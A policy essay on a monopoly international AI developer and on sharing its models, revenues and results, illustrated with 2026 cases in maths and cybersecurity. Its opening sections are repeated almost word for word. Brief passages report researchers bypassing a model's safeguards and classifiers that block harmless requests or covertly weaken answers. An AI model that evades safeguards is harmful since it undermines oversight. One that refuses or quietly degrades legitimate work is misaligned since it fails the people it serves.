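# Sharing models, revenues and scientific results from a monopoly international AI developer

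## The proposal for a single AI developer and the bargain behind it

Several proposals for governing advanced AI would give one organisation, run jointly by a number of governments, the exclusive right to build the most capable AI models. Every other laboratory, public or private, would have to stay below a fixed limit. A state that joined would give up its own frontier programme, meaning any effort by its government or companies to build the most advanced general-purpose AI. In return, it could expect a share of what the organisation produced, in the form of use of the models, scientific results or money. Two American plans of 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan, would similarly have put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority, but neither came into force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists an AI monopoly along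 those lines among the current proposals for governing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

No international AI developer with a monopoly exists in December 2026. Private companies lead the field, and they already hold back stronger models than the ones they sell. Joint development by governments remains an idea, and most versions of it stop short of a monopoly. In August, Uppsala University (2026) published a case for mid-sized economies to pool their resources and build frontier models together, since a country like Sweden probably cannot keep up alone. The policy researcher Miles Brundage favours a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes it as one civilian project into which many countries and companies put their resources. A joint laboratory becomes the sole developer only if everyone else is banned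 from continuing, and that ban is also why states ask for something in exchange.

The ban usually applies above a threshold of compute, the computing power used to train a model. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. European Union law, for example, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk". Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find and count them. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, although Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, note that this is an observed pattern and not guaranteed to hold. As algorithms improve, the same compute produces more capable models, so any threshold would have to come down over time.

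Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without asking anybody. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send requests over a network, usually through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then monitor, limit or end that use.

### Why one developer, and what it would cost states

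The argument for a monopoly is that, under competition, a developer that stops to test its model or waits for a better way to control it loses ground to a rival that carries on. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) traces part of the risk to companies that treat each other as competitors within and across borders. A unified project could choose its own balance between development and safety research, and the signatory states could continue to restrict it as they saw fit. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than humans. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) attributes most of the gain from such a project to a monopoly, which would let the developer pause for a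 few months at dangerous moments, and to a structure that keeps the leading country from sliding into dictatorship.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue against letting everybody build AI systems and inspecting the results. A system may improve rapidly during training, they say, so an audit of the finished product comes too late and somebody must be able to abort the run. The weakness of current tests gives this argument some support. Small changes in a test's wording can shift a model's score, and Scholefield and colleagues report that the British government's AI institute has warned that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. But weak tests are a reason for caution, which does not require a monopoly. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would keep many developers, each subject to audits above a compute threshold, with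 a network of national AI safety institutes that could order a halt.

A monopoly developer might become too powerful. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a CERN for AI might extend the power of international organisations further than almost anything before it, and that in the worst case an oppressive or illegitimate government could capture it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that a successful project could become powerful relative to any one signatory. A state that had closed its own laboratories would be especially vulnerable, because it would depend on the organisation for the technology and would have given up much of its bargaining power.

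There is also a technical objection, and I think it cuts deeper than the political one does.

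## The proposal for a single AI developer and the bargain behind it

Several proposals for governing advanced AI would give one organisation, run jointly by several governments, the exclusive right to build the most capable AI models. Every other laboratory, public or private, would have to stay below a fixed limit. A state that joined would give up its own frontier programme, meaning any effort by its government or companies to build the most advanced general-purpose AI. In return, it could expect a share of what the organisation produced, such as use of the models, scientific results or money. Two American plans of 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan, would have put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under a similar international authority, but neither came into force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counts an AI monopoly along those lines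 among the current proposals for governing superintelligence, that is, AI far beyond human ability.

No such organisation exists in December 2026. Private companies lead the field and already hold back stronger models than the ones they sell. Joint development by governments remains an idea, and some versions of it are milder than a monopoly. In August, Uppsala University (2026) published a case for a partnership in which mid-sized economies would pool their resources to build frontier models, since a country like Sweden probably cannot keep up alone. The policy researcher Miles Brundage favours a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. He describes it in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* as a single civilian project in which many countries and companies pool their resources. Such a project would become the sole developer only if others were banned from continuing their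 own work, and that ban gives states a reason to ask for something in exchange.

The ban usually applies to training runs above a threshold of compute, the computing power used to train a model. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For comparison, European Union law sets the threshold for general-purpose models "with systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors can find and count chips because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, note that this link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. Better algorithms also get more out of the same compute, so any threshold would have to come down over time.

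Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without asking permission. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send requests over a network, usually through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then monitor, limit or end their use.

### Why one developer, and what it would cost states

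The argument for a monopoly is that under competition, a developer that stops to test its model, or waits for a better way to control it, loses ground to rivals that don't. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) traces part of the risk to companies that treat each other as competitors within and across borders. A unified project could choose its own balance between development and safety research, and the signatory states could continue to restrict it as they saw fit. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, reasons similarly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than humans. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) attributes most of the gain from an international project to a monopoly, which would let the developer pause for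 a few months at dangerous moments, and to a structure that keeps the leading country from sliding into dictatorship.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue against letting everybody build AI systems and inspecting the results. A system may improve rapidly while it is still in training, so an audit of the finished product would come too late, and somebody must be able to abort the run. Current testing methods give this argument some support. Small changes in the wording of a test can shift a model's score, and Scholefield and colleagues report that the British government's AI institute has warned that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Weak tests are a reason for caution, but that does not have to mean a monopoly. Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend a treaty under which many developers remain, each subject to audits above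 a compute threshold, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a halt.

The obvious worry is that a monopoly would have too much power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) warns that a CERN for AI could be among the most radical extensions ever of the power of international organisations, and that in the worst case an oppressive or illegitimate government could gain sole control of the technology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that a successful project could become powerful relative to any one signatory. A state that had closed its own laboratories would be especially vulnerable, because it would depend on the organisation for the technology and would have given up much of its bargaining power.

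If nobody knows how to keep control of a far more capable system, exempting an international laboratory from the limit is no safer than exempting a company, however good the laboratory's security. And if the limit is so low that crossing it does no harm, states will want to cross it for projects of their own. Some proposals respond with an upper limit that binds the joint laboratory too. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by the policy researcher Tolga Bilge under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory may train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody may train them above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory then has a monopoly only between the two limits, and can share only what it produces in that range.

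For the states that sign, the renunciation, a binding promise to stop or forgo a frontier programme, takes effect with the treaty, while the benefits come later and only if the organisation succeeds. A country with leading companies would give up a lead, whereas a country without them would mostly give up the chance of catching up. Hausenloy and colleagues expect membership itself to attract states on the sidelines, because it would give them a say in how the technology develops. Forethought argues that if the United States built AGI alone, other countries would have little control over it, little share in its benefits and, at worst, no power left at all. A government with such poor prospects might accept a modest offer, but one that expected to win the race would want a very good one.

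### Three designs

MAGIC would have four features. It would be exclusive, the only institution permitted to train models above the threshold. It would put safety first. Its researchers would start at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and try to match its abilities in a form they could prove safe before moving slowly to more capable models. Without that proof, they would stop and wait. It would be secure, with computers cut off from the internet, background checks, compartmentalised work and possible prison sentences for leaks. And it would be collective, with member states supporting it and sharing the benefits.

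To enforce the monopoly, signatories would order cloud-computing providers to block anyone else's training runs above a set size, and would verify one another's compliance. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. In the longer term, signatories would track AI chips and refuse to export them or the equipment to make them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those for reading medical images or detecting fraud, would continue as before.

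Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. One of their examples is a cure for cancer. General-purpose systems would follow only if the earlier ones proved safe enough. Member states would then use these systems to automate a large part of human labour, which would yield profits. Sharing a scientific finding with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member can have all of it, but profits have to be divided. The hard problem of division therefore arises in the later stage, for which Hausenloy and colleagues call for an "equitable" distribution without giving a formula.

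Hausenloy and colleagues also don't specify whether a member state would receive a general system's weights or only hosted access to it. Some of their safety rules would limit what is shared. A technique that makes small models stronger might make large ones dangerous, so they want MAGIC's research vetted before any outside researcher sees it, including researchers from signatory countries. Few of the many states taking part in the ban would therefore take part in the most advanced research. Proposals also differ on who would receive the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues promise them to signatories, while *Taking Control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) gives the same consortium the task of distributing them globally.

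The laboratory in *A Narrow Path* (2024) is called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Miotti and Bilge wrote the plan with Dave Kasten and James Newport. ControlAI, a non-profit that works on security risks from advanced AI, presents it as its comprehensive policy proposal in *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025). The plan begins with measures to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions, including GUARD, would then keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. Humanity would develop the science for transformative AI under human control only after that.

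Miotti and his co-authors hold out the prospect of an end to disease and extreme poverty, almost limitless energy, and longer, healthier lives for all of humanity. These broad aims do not specify which state would receive what, or in what form. The 20 years also matter, because a government that signed at the start might wait a generation for the largest rewards. When the plan appeared on the online forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that industry would accept it more readily if GUARD could raise revenue as companies do, by selling stock and API subscriptions. That would give GUARD an income, but sharing would then depend on price, and poor member states might be unable to afford what they had the right to buy.

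Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" is named after the international organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, and it is much more specific about money and votes. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Large companies could too, but without a vote. The organisation would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MAGIC would hold capability back until its researchers had their proof, whereas Forethought accepts faster progress in exchange for a lead long enough to slow down at crucial points. The organisation could develop general systems and profit from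 them without first completing a stage of narrow science.

The ban applies to training above 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. A member could exceed it with the organisation's approval, under oversight to check that the new model did not gain the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way.

Members would receive influence over decisions, the right to buy advanced chips and a share of profits in proportion to their investment. Non-members that kept to the ban would get a smaller set of benefits. Decisions about when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and whether to pass the commercial rights to a private company all count as major, and need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold just over half, so it could block any of these decisions but could not pass one alone. A state would therefore sign knowing roughly how it would be paid,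 but not which models it could use. The payment terms are also provisional, because the treaty is due to be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

### What benefit sharing can consist of

A 2025 report by Claire Dennis and seven co-authors for GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, distinguishes between the very different things "benefits" can mean. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of that report by Clare, Manning and Dennis, defines benefit sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate international access" to the economic or wider social benefits of AI.

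They distinguish three forms of sharing. A country or company can share the resources used to develop AI (compute, data sets, training for engineers, and knowledge of how to build models). It can share access to finished systems, for instance through subsidies or lower prices in poorer countries. Or it can share financial proceeds, perhaps through a global fund that buys stakes in AI companies and pays out the dividends internationally.

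Some advocates of sharing want economic growth and development in places that AI would otherwise reach late. Others want technological self-determination, so that fewer countries depend on foreign systems they cannot influence. A third motive is geopolitical. A leading state may share to win partners and markets from a rival, to make access conditional on safety standards, or to make losing the AI race look less damaging. The bargain behind a sole developer is mainly geopolitical, since the benefits are meant to make the ban acceptable.

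The recipient states may care more about self-determination. Development resources serve that aim best because they let a country build its own models. A treaty that forbids frontier training could provide these resources for work below the threshold but hardly for work above it, which leaves access and money. Money lets the recipient choose how to use it but gives it no part in developing the technology. Access creates a dependence that the supplier may later exploit, as Clare and colleagues warn. Uppsala University makes the related point that using a frontier model does nothing about the safety risks of the technology itself, for which a country needs a say in training, oversight and the pace of development. A vote in the organisation would provide some of that say. Handing over control rights and model weights would be a much larger concession, because it changes the relative strength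 of giver and receiver and so shares power as well as benefits.

Clare and colleagues also consider whether deliberate sharing is needed, given how fast markets spread AI. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of API access has fallen rapidly. This argument is much weaker under a sole developer, because companies cut prices and enter new countries to compete for users, and the treaty would end that competition at the frontier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposed a public-private "Frontier AI Collaborative", comparable to the vaccine alliance Gavi, to bring advanced AI to underserved societies. Such a body could work alongside commercial suppliers. With a sole developer, older and smaller models would still circulate, but states could get the most capable ones only from the organisation,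 on whatever terms the treaty had secured.

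## Giving away products instead of the capacity to make them

A monopoly developer could be the only user of its best models and give member states the results, such as a vaccine design, a fix for a flaw in widely used software or the proof of a theorem. This appeals to people who worry about misuse, because every additional user of a powerful model adds risk. Whether it would satisfy a government that had closed its own laboratories depends on how much that government could do with the results.

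### Benefit sharing and power sharing

Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses what the United States could offer other countries in return for cooperation on AI, though Justen notes that a joint project such as a CERN for AI could use the same approach. He distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which makes the receiver significantly stronger relative to the giver. Providing monetary aid or monitored use of a model is benefit sharing, while providing model weights, offensive military technology or a veto over key development decisions is power sharing.

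Justen admits that the distinction between benefits and power is not sharp. Money is his standard example of a benefit, but a very large payment that the giver cannot revoke resembles power. He still makes the distinction because he thinks sharing benefits alone limits what a deal can achieve. To get another state to sacrifice something as significant as its own advanced AI programme, the United States may have to share power. Otherwise China, for example, might fear that the Americans would break the agreement, keep full control of the technology and give it little in return for its sacrifice.

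It is hard to tell in advance whether a gift will make the receiver "significantly" stronger. An easier question is whether the receiver will be able to do something on its own that the giver cannot stop or withdraw. Model weights make this possible, but hosted access doesn't, because the developer can close the account. A published vaccine design also gives the receiver a lasting, independent ability, since nobody can take it back, but hardly anyone would say that one more vaccine shifts the balance of power. The breadth of the ability therefore matters too, because a vaccine design is useful for making one vaccine, while a general model is useful for almost any task.

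The forms of sharing below run roughly from the least to the most empowering.

| What the developer shares | Can the developer withdraw it? | What the receiver can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A published result, such as a proof | No | Use that result and build on it |
| A finished product, such as a vaccine or a software patch | Not what it has delivered, but it can hold back updates | Deal with one problem |
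| A narrow tool, such as a program that predicts protein shapes | Only if the developer hosts it | Solve many problems of one kind |
| Hosted use of a general model | Yes, at any time | Keep the answers it already has |
| Model weights | No | Run and alter the model for any purpose |
| Training know-how | No | Build new models, given enough chips |

Hosted use of a general model may be worth more than a library of published results while it lasts, because users can ask their own questions. Once it ends, they have only the answers they saved. A cautious government might therefore prefer a smaller gift that it can keep. Justen similarly argues that a benefit requires a more credible promise if the giver can easily revoke it.

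The order also depends on the model. Justen suggests that a leading state could share models one to three generations behind its best, or restrict their speed and the number of copies that run at once. The weights of an old model with modest abilities might empower a country less than hosted use of the newest system. He also considers narrow models for uses such as healthcare or supply chain management, partly because general models are harder to evaluate. But a narrow model for finding flaws in other countries' software could be more dangerous than a general model that refuses such requests.

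Training know-how comes last because it lets a state make the next model. A state with only the weights can modify the model it has, but that model will go out of date. A treaty that bans frontier training would leave a state no lawful use for the know-how, but the state would still have it if it left the treaty.

### The case for sharing only products

MAGIC would begin by sharing scientific results, which are at the top of that table. Hausenloy and colleagues base their argument on the near-zero cost of an extra copy and on a safety check before each release. Their argument also depends on the unstated premise that a finished product does not reveal how the model works. If it did, recipients could use the products to build a rival.

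Information costs almost nothing to copy, but putting it to use can take much more money or time. Copying a vaccine design is by far the cheapest step in vaccinating a child. The doses also need clinical trials, factories, refrigeration and nurses, and may need a licence if somebody holds a patent. A software patch needs much less further work because the file is the product, although technicians still have to install it. A mathematical proof costs nothing to copy but can take experts months to understand. A weapons design that an AI system has produced automatically is dangerous because it is also free to copy.

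"Checking before release" can mean checking that a product works or checking that it does no harm. Checking that a proof works is comparatively easy, since a computer can do much of the work. A vaccine is harder to check, because nobody can be sure of its effects until people have taken it. Engineers can test a patch, but a government that distrusted the organisation would want to read the code, in case somebody had hidden a back door in it. Even a correct and well-intentioned patch can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old version of the program with the new one, work out what the flaw was and exploit it on every computer that still runs the old version. If a test shows that the weapons design works, that is the reason to withhold it, so the organisation needs a rule on secrecy as well as a laboratory.

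The premise about disclosure is the strongest. A rival could learn very little about how to train a model from a molecule it designed or a few lines of code it repaired. A proof may contain new mathematical techniques, but it does not reveal the model's weights. Large collections of a model's outputs can help someone train an imitation, but a modest number of finished products would be of little use for that. AI research is the clear exception, because publishing a method for improving a small model's performance gives away some of the capacity that the monopoly was supposed to contain.

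However, a product can be dangerous even if it reveals nothing about the model. The weapons design reveals nothing, but sharing it is still power sharing by Justen's definition. Defensive products can also carry risks. Justen warns that better missile defences could undermine long-standing deterrence, and that Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared the benefits of nuclear energy, may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. An organisation that shared only products would therefore still have to judge them one by one. The case for sharing is strongest for proofs, good for most patches, and good for vaccines if someone also pays for the doses.

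### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI, a private company, carried out something close to this policy in the autumn of 2026. It began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company put 722 manuscripts on 372 problems into a public repository, but it did not release the model.

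OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases in another 27%. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000.

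Many of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, puts the proportion at around 45%. A recipient still has to check that the statement in the code matches the one in the paper. The post gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If a programmer forgets to exclude zero, the statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a statement, but will not accept any proof of it.

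This matters for the October release because the code sometimes covers less than the paper. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A ministry that received hundreds of results in this form would need its own experts to identify which ones the computer had fully checked.

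A country that receives a proof might also need a very large computer to check it. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. When the mathematician behind the Xena blog tried to check it, he quickly ran out of memory. He could finish only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most proofs are far smaller, but a poor country could easily end up having to borrow the developer's computers to check the proofs it was given.

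OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but results released together often depend on each other. For instance, the proof that settles Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers relies on two other new results from the same release. An organisation that handed out vaccines or engineering designs in such quantities would need a quick way to trace and recall everything built on a mistake.

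Mathematicians could read the papers, correct them and use them in their own work, but they could not ask the model their own questions. They also could not see how it had reached most of the results, because OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten.

A week earlier, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had asked for more. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. It calls on AI companies to publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. It also asks them to explain how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. The panel's basic request was that companies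 stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, and it warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) summarized part of the advice as saying that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their frontier models.

OpenAI met some of these requests. In its release announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it gives the average computing cost and promises money for workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results. It also promises to improve citations and exposition in future, and says it is working to release the model responsibly.

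Few fields suit the sharing of results better than mathematics. Its results cost nothing to copy, computers can check many of them, and nobody needs a factory to use them. The mathematicians wanted the model anyway. Governments might see things differently. Mathematicians enjoy solving problems and build careers on it, whereas a health minister may not care who designed a vaccine. The mathematicians also had no treaty offering them results in exchange for greater safety. Still, a private company could not satisfy one academic discipline with finished results, so it would be optimistic to assume that states with strong scientific communities would settle for them.

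### Dependence, priorities and factories

A country that receives only products cannot make new ones itself, so sharing only products could deepen the dependence on foreign AI that Dennis and colleagues warn about in their report for GovAI. People with hosted access at least learn how to use a model, which people who receive only its output do not.

One reply is that nobody can cut off a result that is already public, so a vaccine design is safer to rely on than an account on the organisation's computers. This is convincing for results that last, such as a theorem. But viruses mutate and attackers keep finding new software flaws, so a country that relied on the organisation for vaccines and patches would also need next year's, and the organisation could attach conditions to them. The organisation could remove this threat by publishing every product to the whole world at once, since it could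 not then withhold products from one country without withholding them from all. But states that had refused to join would also receive everything, which would remove much of the reason for joining.

A treaty could do more to limit the loss of skills. Countries could keep building narrow systems below the training threshold, as Hausenloy and colleagues intend. The organisation could also adopt AGMAI's principle that companies releasing results nobody yet understands should fund the work of understanding them, and that the mathematical community should direct that work. It could fund universities in member states on similar terms. Their staff could then judge, adapt and maintain what the organisation sent them, although they still couldn't produce it.

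A developer that shares only results can also decide what the model works on. OpenAI picked the 4,000 problems, and the solutions include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Choosing famous problems makes sense for a company that wants to demonstrate a model, but it does little for a country whose main crop has a disease that no rich country worries about. If the sole developer followed the interests of its largest funders, smaller members might receive many excellent solutions to problems that matter mainly to others.

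The organisation could let each member submit problems, and publish whose problems it had worked on and with what success. For mathematics the running costs would be trivial. The estimate by Leech and colleagues implies that all 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, excluding the cost of training the model, if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. Drugs and crops would be much more expensive because they need experiments. Submitting a problem can also give away a secret. A government that asked for help with a weakness in its electricity grid would reveal that weakness to an organisation in which its rivals had seats. If the organisation answered any reasonable question promptly, it would in effect be offering hosted use of the model, with its staff entering the requests.

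The remaining objection, that many products are useless without factories, clinics or trained people, is true but also applies to the alternatives. As Dennis and colleagues point out, running AI systems takes computing hardware and reliable internet access, so countries with few computers and poor connections may benefit less. Using model weights takes even more, since the most capable models need a data centre. A finished vaccine requires less than either of these, since it needs only a refrigerator and a nurse.

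The objection counts heavily against an organisation that shares designs and considers its duty done. Dennis and colleagues recommend funding basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals as promising, low-risk steps that donors could take immediately. The equivalent for medicine would be to pay for production and delivery as well as the design. Each additional recipient would cost money, and members would have to agree on who pays. If they did not, a free vaccine design would mainly help countries that already had a factory to produce the vaccine.

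## Who may use which model

A state that could use the sole developer's models on its own questions would depend less on what other people thought worth solving. But every user adds some risk of misuse, and the developer would not have enough compute for everyone. Tiered access, which gives different users different models, limits or safeguards, could address both problems. Every tier is hosted access, so the developer can move a user up or down at any time.

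### What a developer can vary

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists offering older or narrow models among its controls. People have had longer to find out what an older model can do, and defenders have had longer to prepare for it. But its answers are worse, which matters most when the user has an opponent. A bank that checks its software for security flaws with last year's model may miss one that a thief finds after somehow obtaining this year's.

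A narrow model usually has fewer ways to go wrong, but a health ministry cannot use a model for protein shapes to plan vaccine deliveries.

Safeguards leave the model's abilities in place but block some uses of them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Classifiers also stop harmless work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. One new classifier stopped a known trick for evading the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupted routine programming more often.

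A developer can also hide its safeguards. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users who asked for help with building frontier AI could get deliberately weakened answers without knowing it. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers protested, and within a day or so Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. These researchers could at least compare Fable's answers with a competitor's. A state that relied on a sole developer could not make that comparison without a competitor, so a treaty would need to forbid hidden limits and let inspectors look for them.

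Limits on speed and volume slow down any misuse that needs scale, such as an automated attack on thousands of networks or an attempt to copy a model through its outputs. They also slow down legitimate large-scale work, such as screening a million compounds for a new drug.

Monitoring can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from any single request, but it reduces users' privacy. Justen suggests that the developer could monitor use in real time, audit it periodically or hardly monitor it at all, depending on how much it trusts the user.

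The power to revoke access limits the damage from mistakes in all the other settings, because the developer can cut off someone it should never have admitted. For governments, this may be the most burdensome setting. A government that had built its tax office or hospitals around the model would need a plan for losing it overnight.

One setting can partly replace another. For example, a developer that knows who its users are and records what they do can remove some safeguards with less risk. Anthropic's tiers work roughly this way.

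### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for a general release. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair that software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations.

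In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, from over 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two conditions for joining: a successful attack on the organisation's software could be catastrophic, and the organisation meets security requirements. For most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

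That same month, Anthropic began offering one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 went to selected users with some safeguards lifted. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from November. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable 5.2. If a classifier flags a request, a weaker model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. At the June launch, Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same price as for Fable, so vetting, rather than price, keeps most people out.

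Security professionals apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a system to test it | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
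| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a passport or similar document, and organisations with their registration details. All applicants must describe their security work. For Red Team Access, they also need evidence of competence, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and must run background checks on their staff. Government teams can apply too, if they name their leader and give their approximate size. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic bans some activities in all tiers, including extortion and election interference, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

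Some customers get only a model's output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a company's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot tell the model to write an attack. A sole developer could likewise limit its most restricted tier to finished products, for users it would not trust with the model itself.

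In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic said. The group combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

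The evidence on finding new flaws was weaker. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Glasswing also included up to $100 million of free use, and the extra searching this allowed may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that if such abilities became widely available, companies would probably have to fix software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

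Seven months is a short lead, and a restriction like Glasswing's only works while nobody else offers a similar model freely. Anthropic expected many other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months. A sole developer could keep a model restricted for as long as it liked, which would give defenders more time, but it would also face no competitive pressure to open the model up.

Customers can lose access to a model quickly. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the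 order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws, which less capable models could also find. Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggests that foreign governments could take the episode as a warning not to build their future on American AI. An international developer would need several governments to agree before it cut off anyone's access. But the country hosting its data centres could still send in the police or switch off their electricity.

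### Four applicants for the same model

Suppose four applicants want the sole developer's newest model, without the safeguards that interfere with their work. The health ministry of a poor country outside the organisation wants to design a vaccine against a new virus. The defence ministry of a founding member wants to search its own networks for flaws. A large bank in another member state wants to test its payment system. A student in the same country as the bank is writing a thesis on malicious software.

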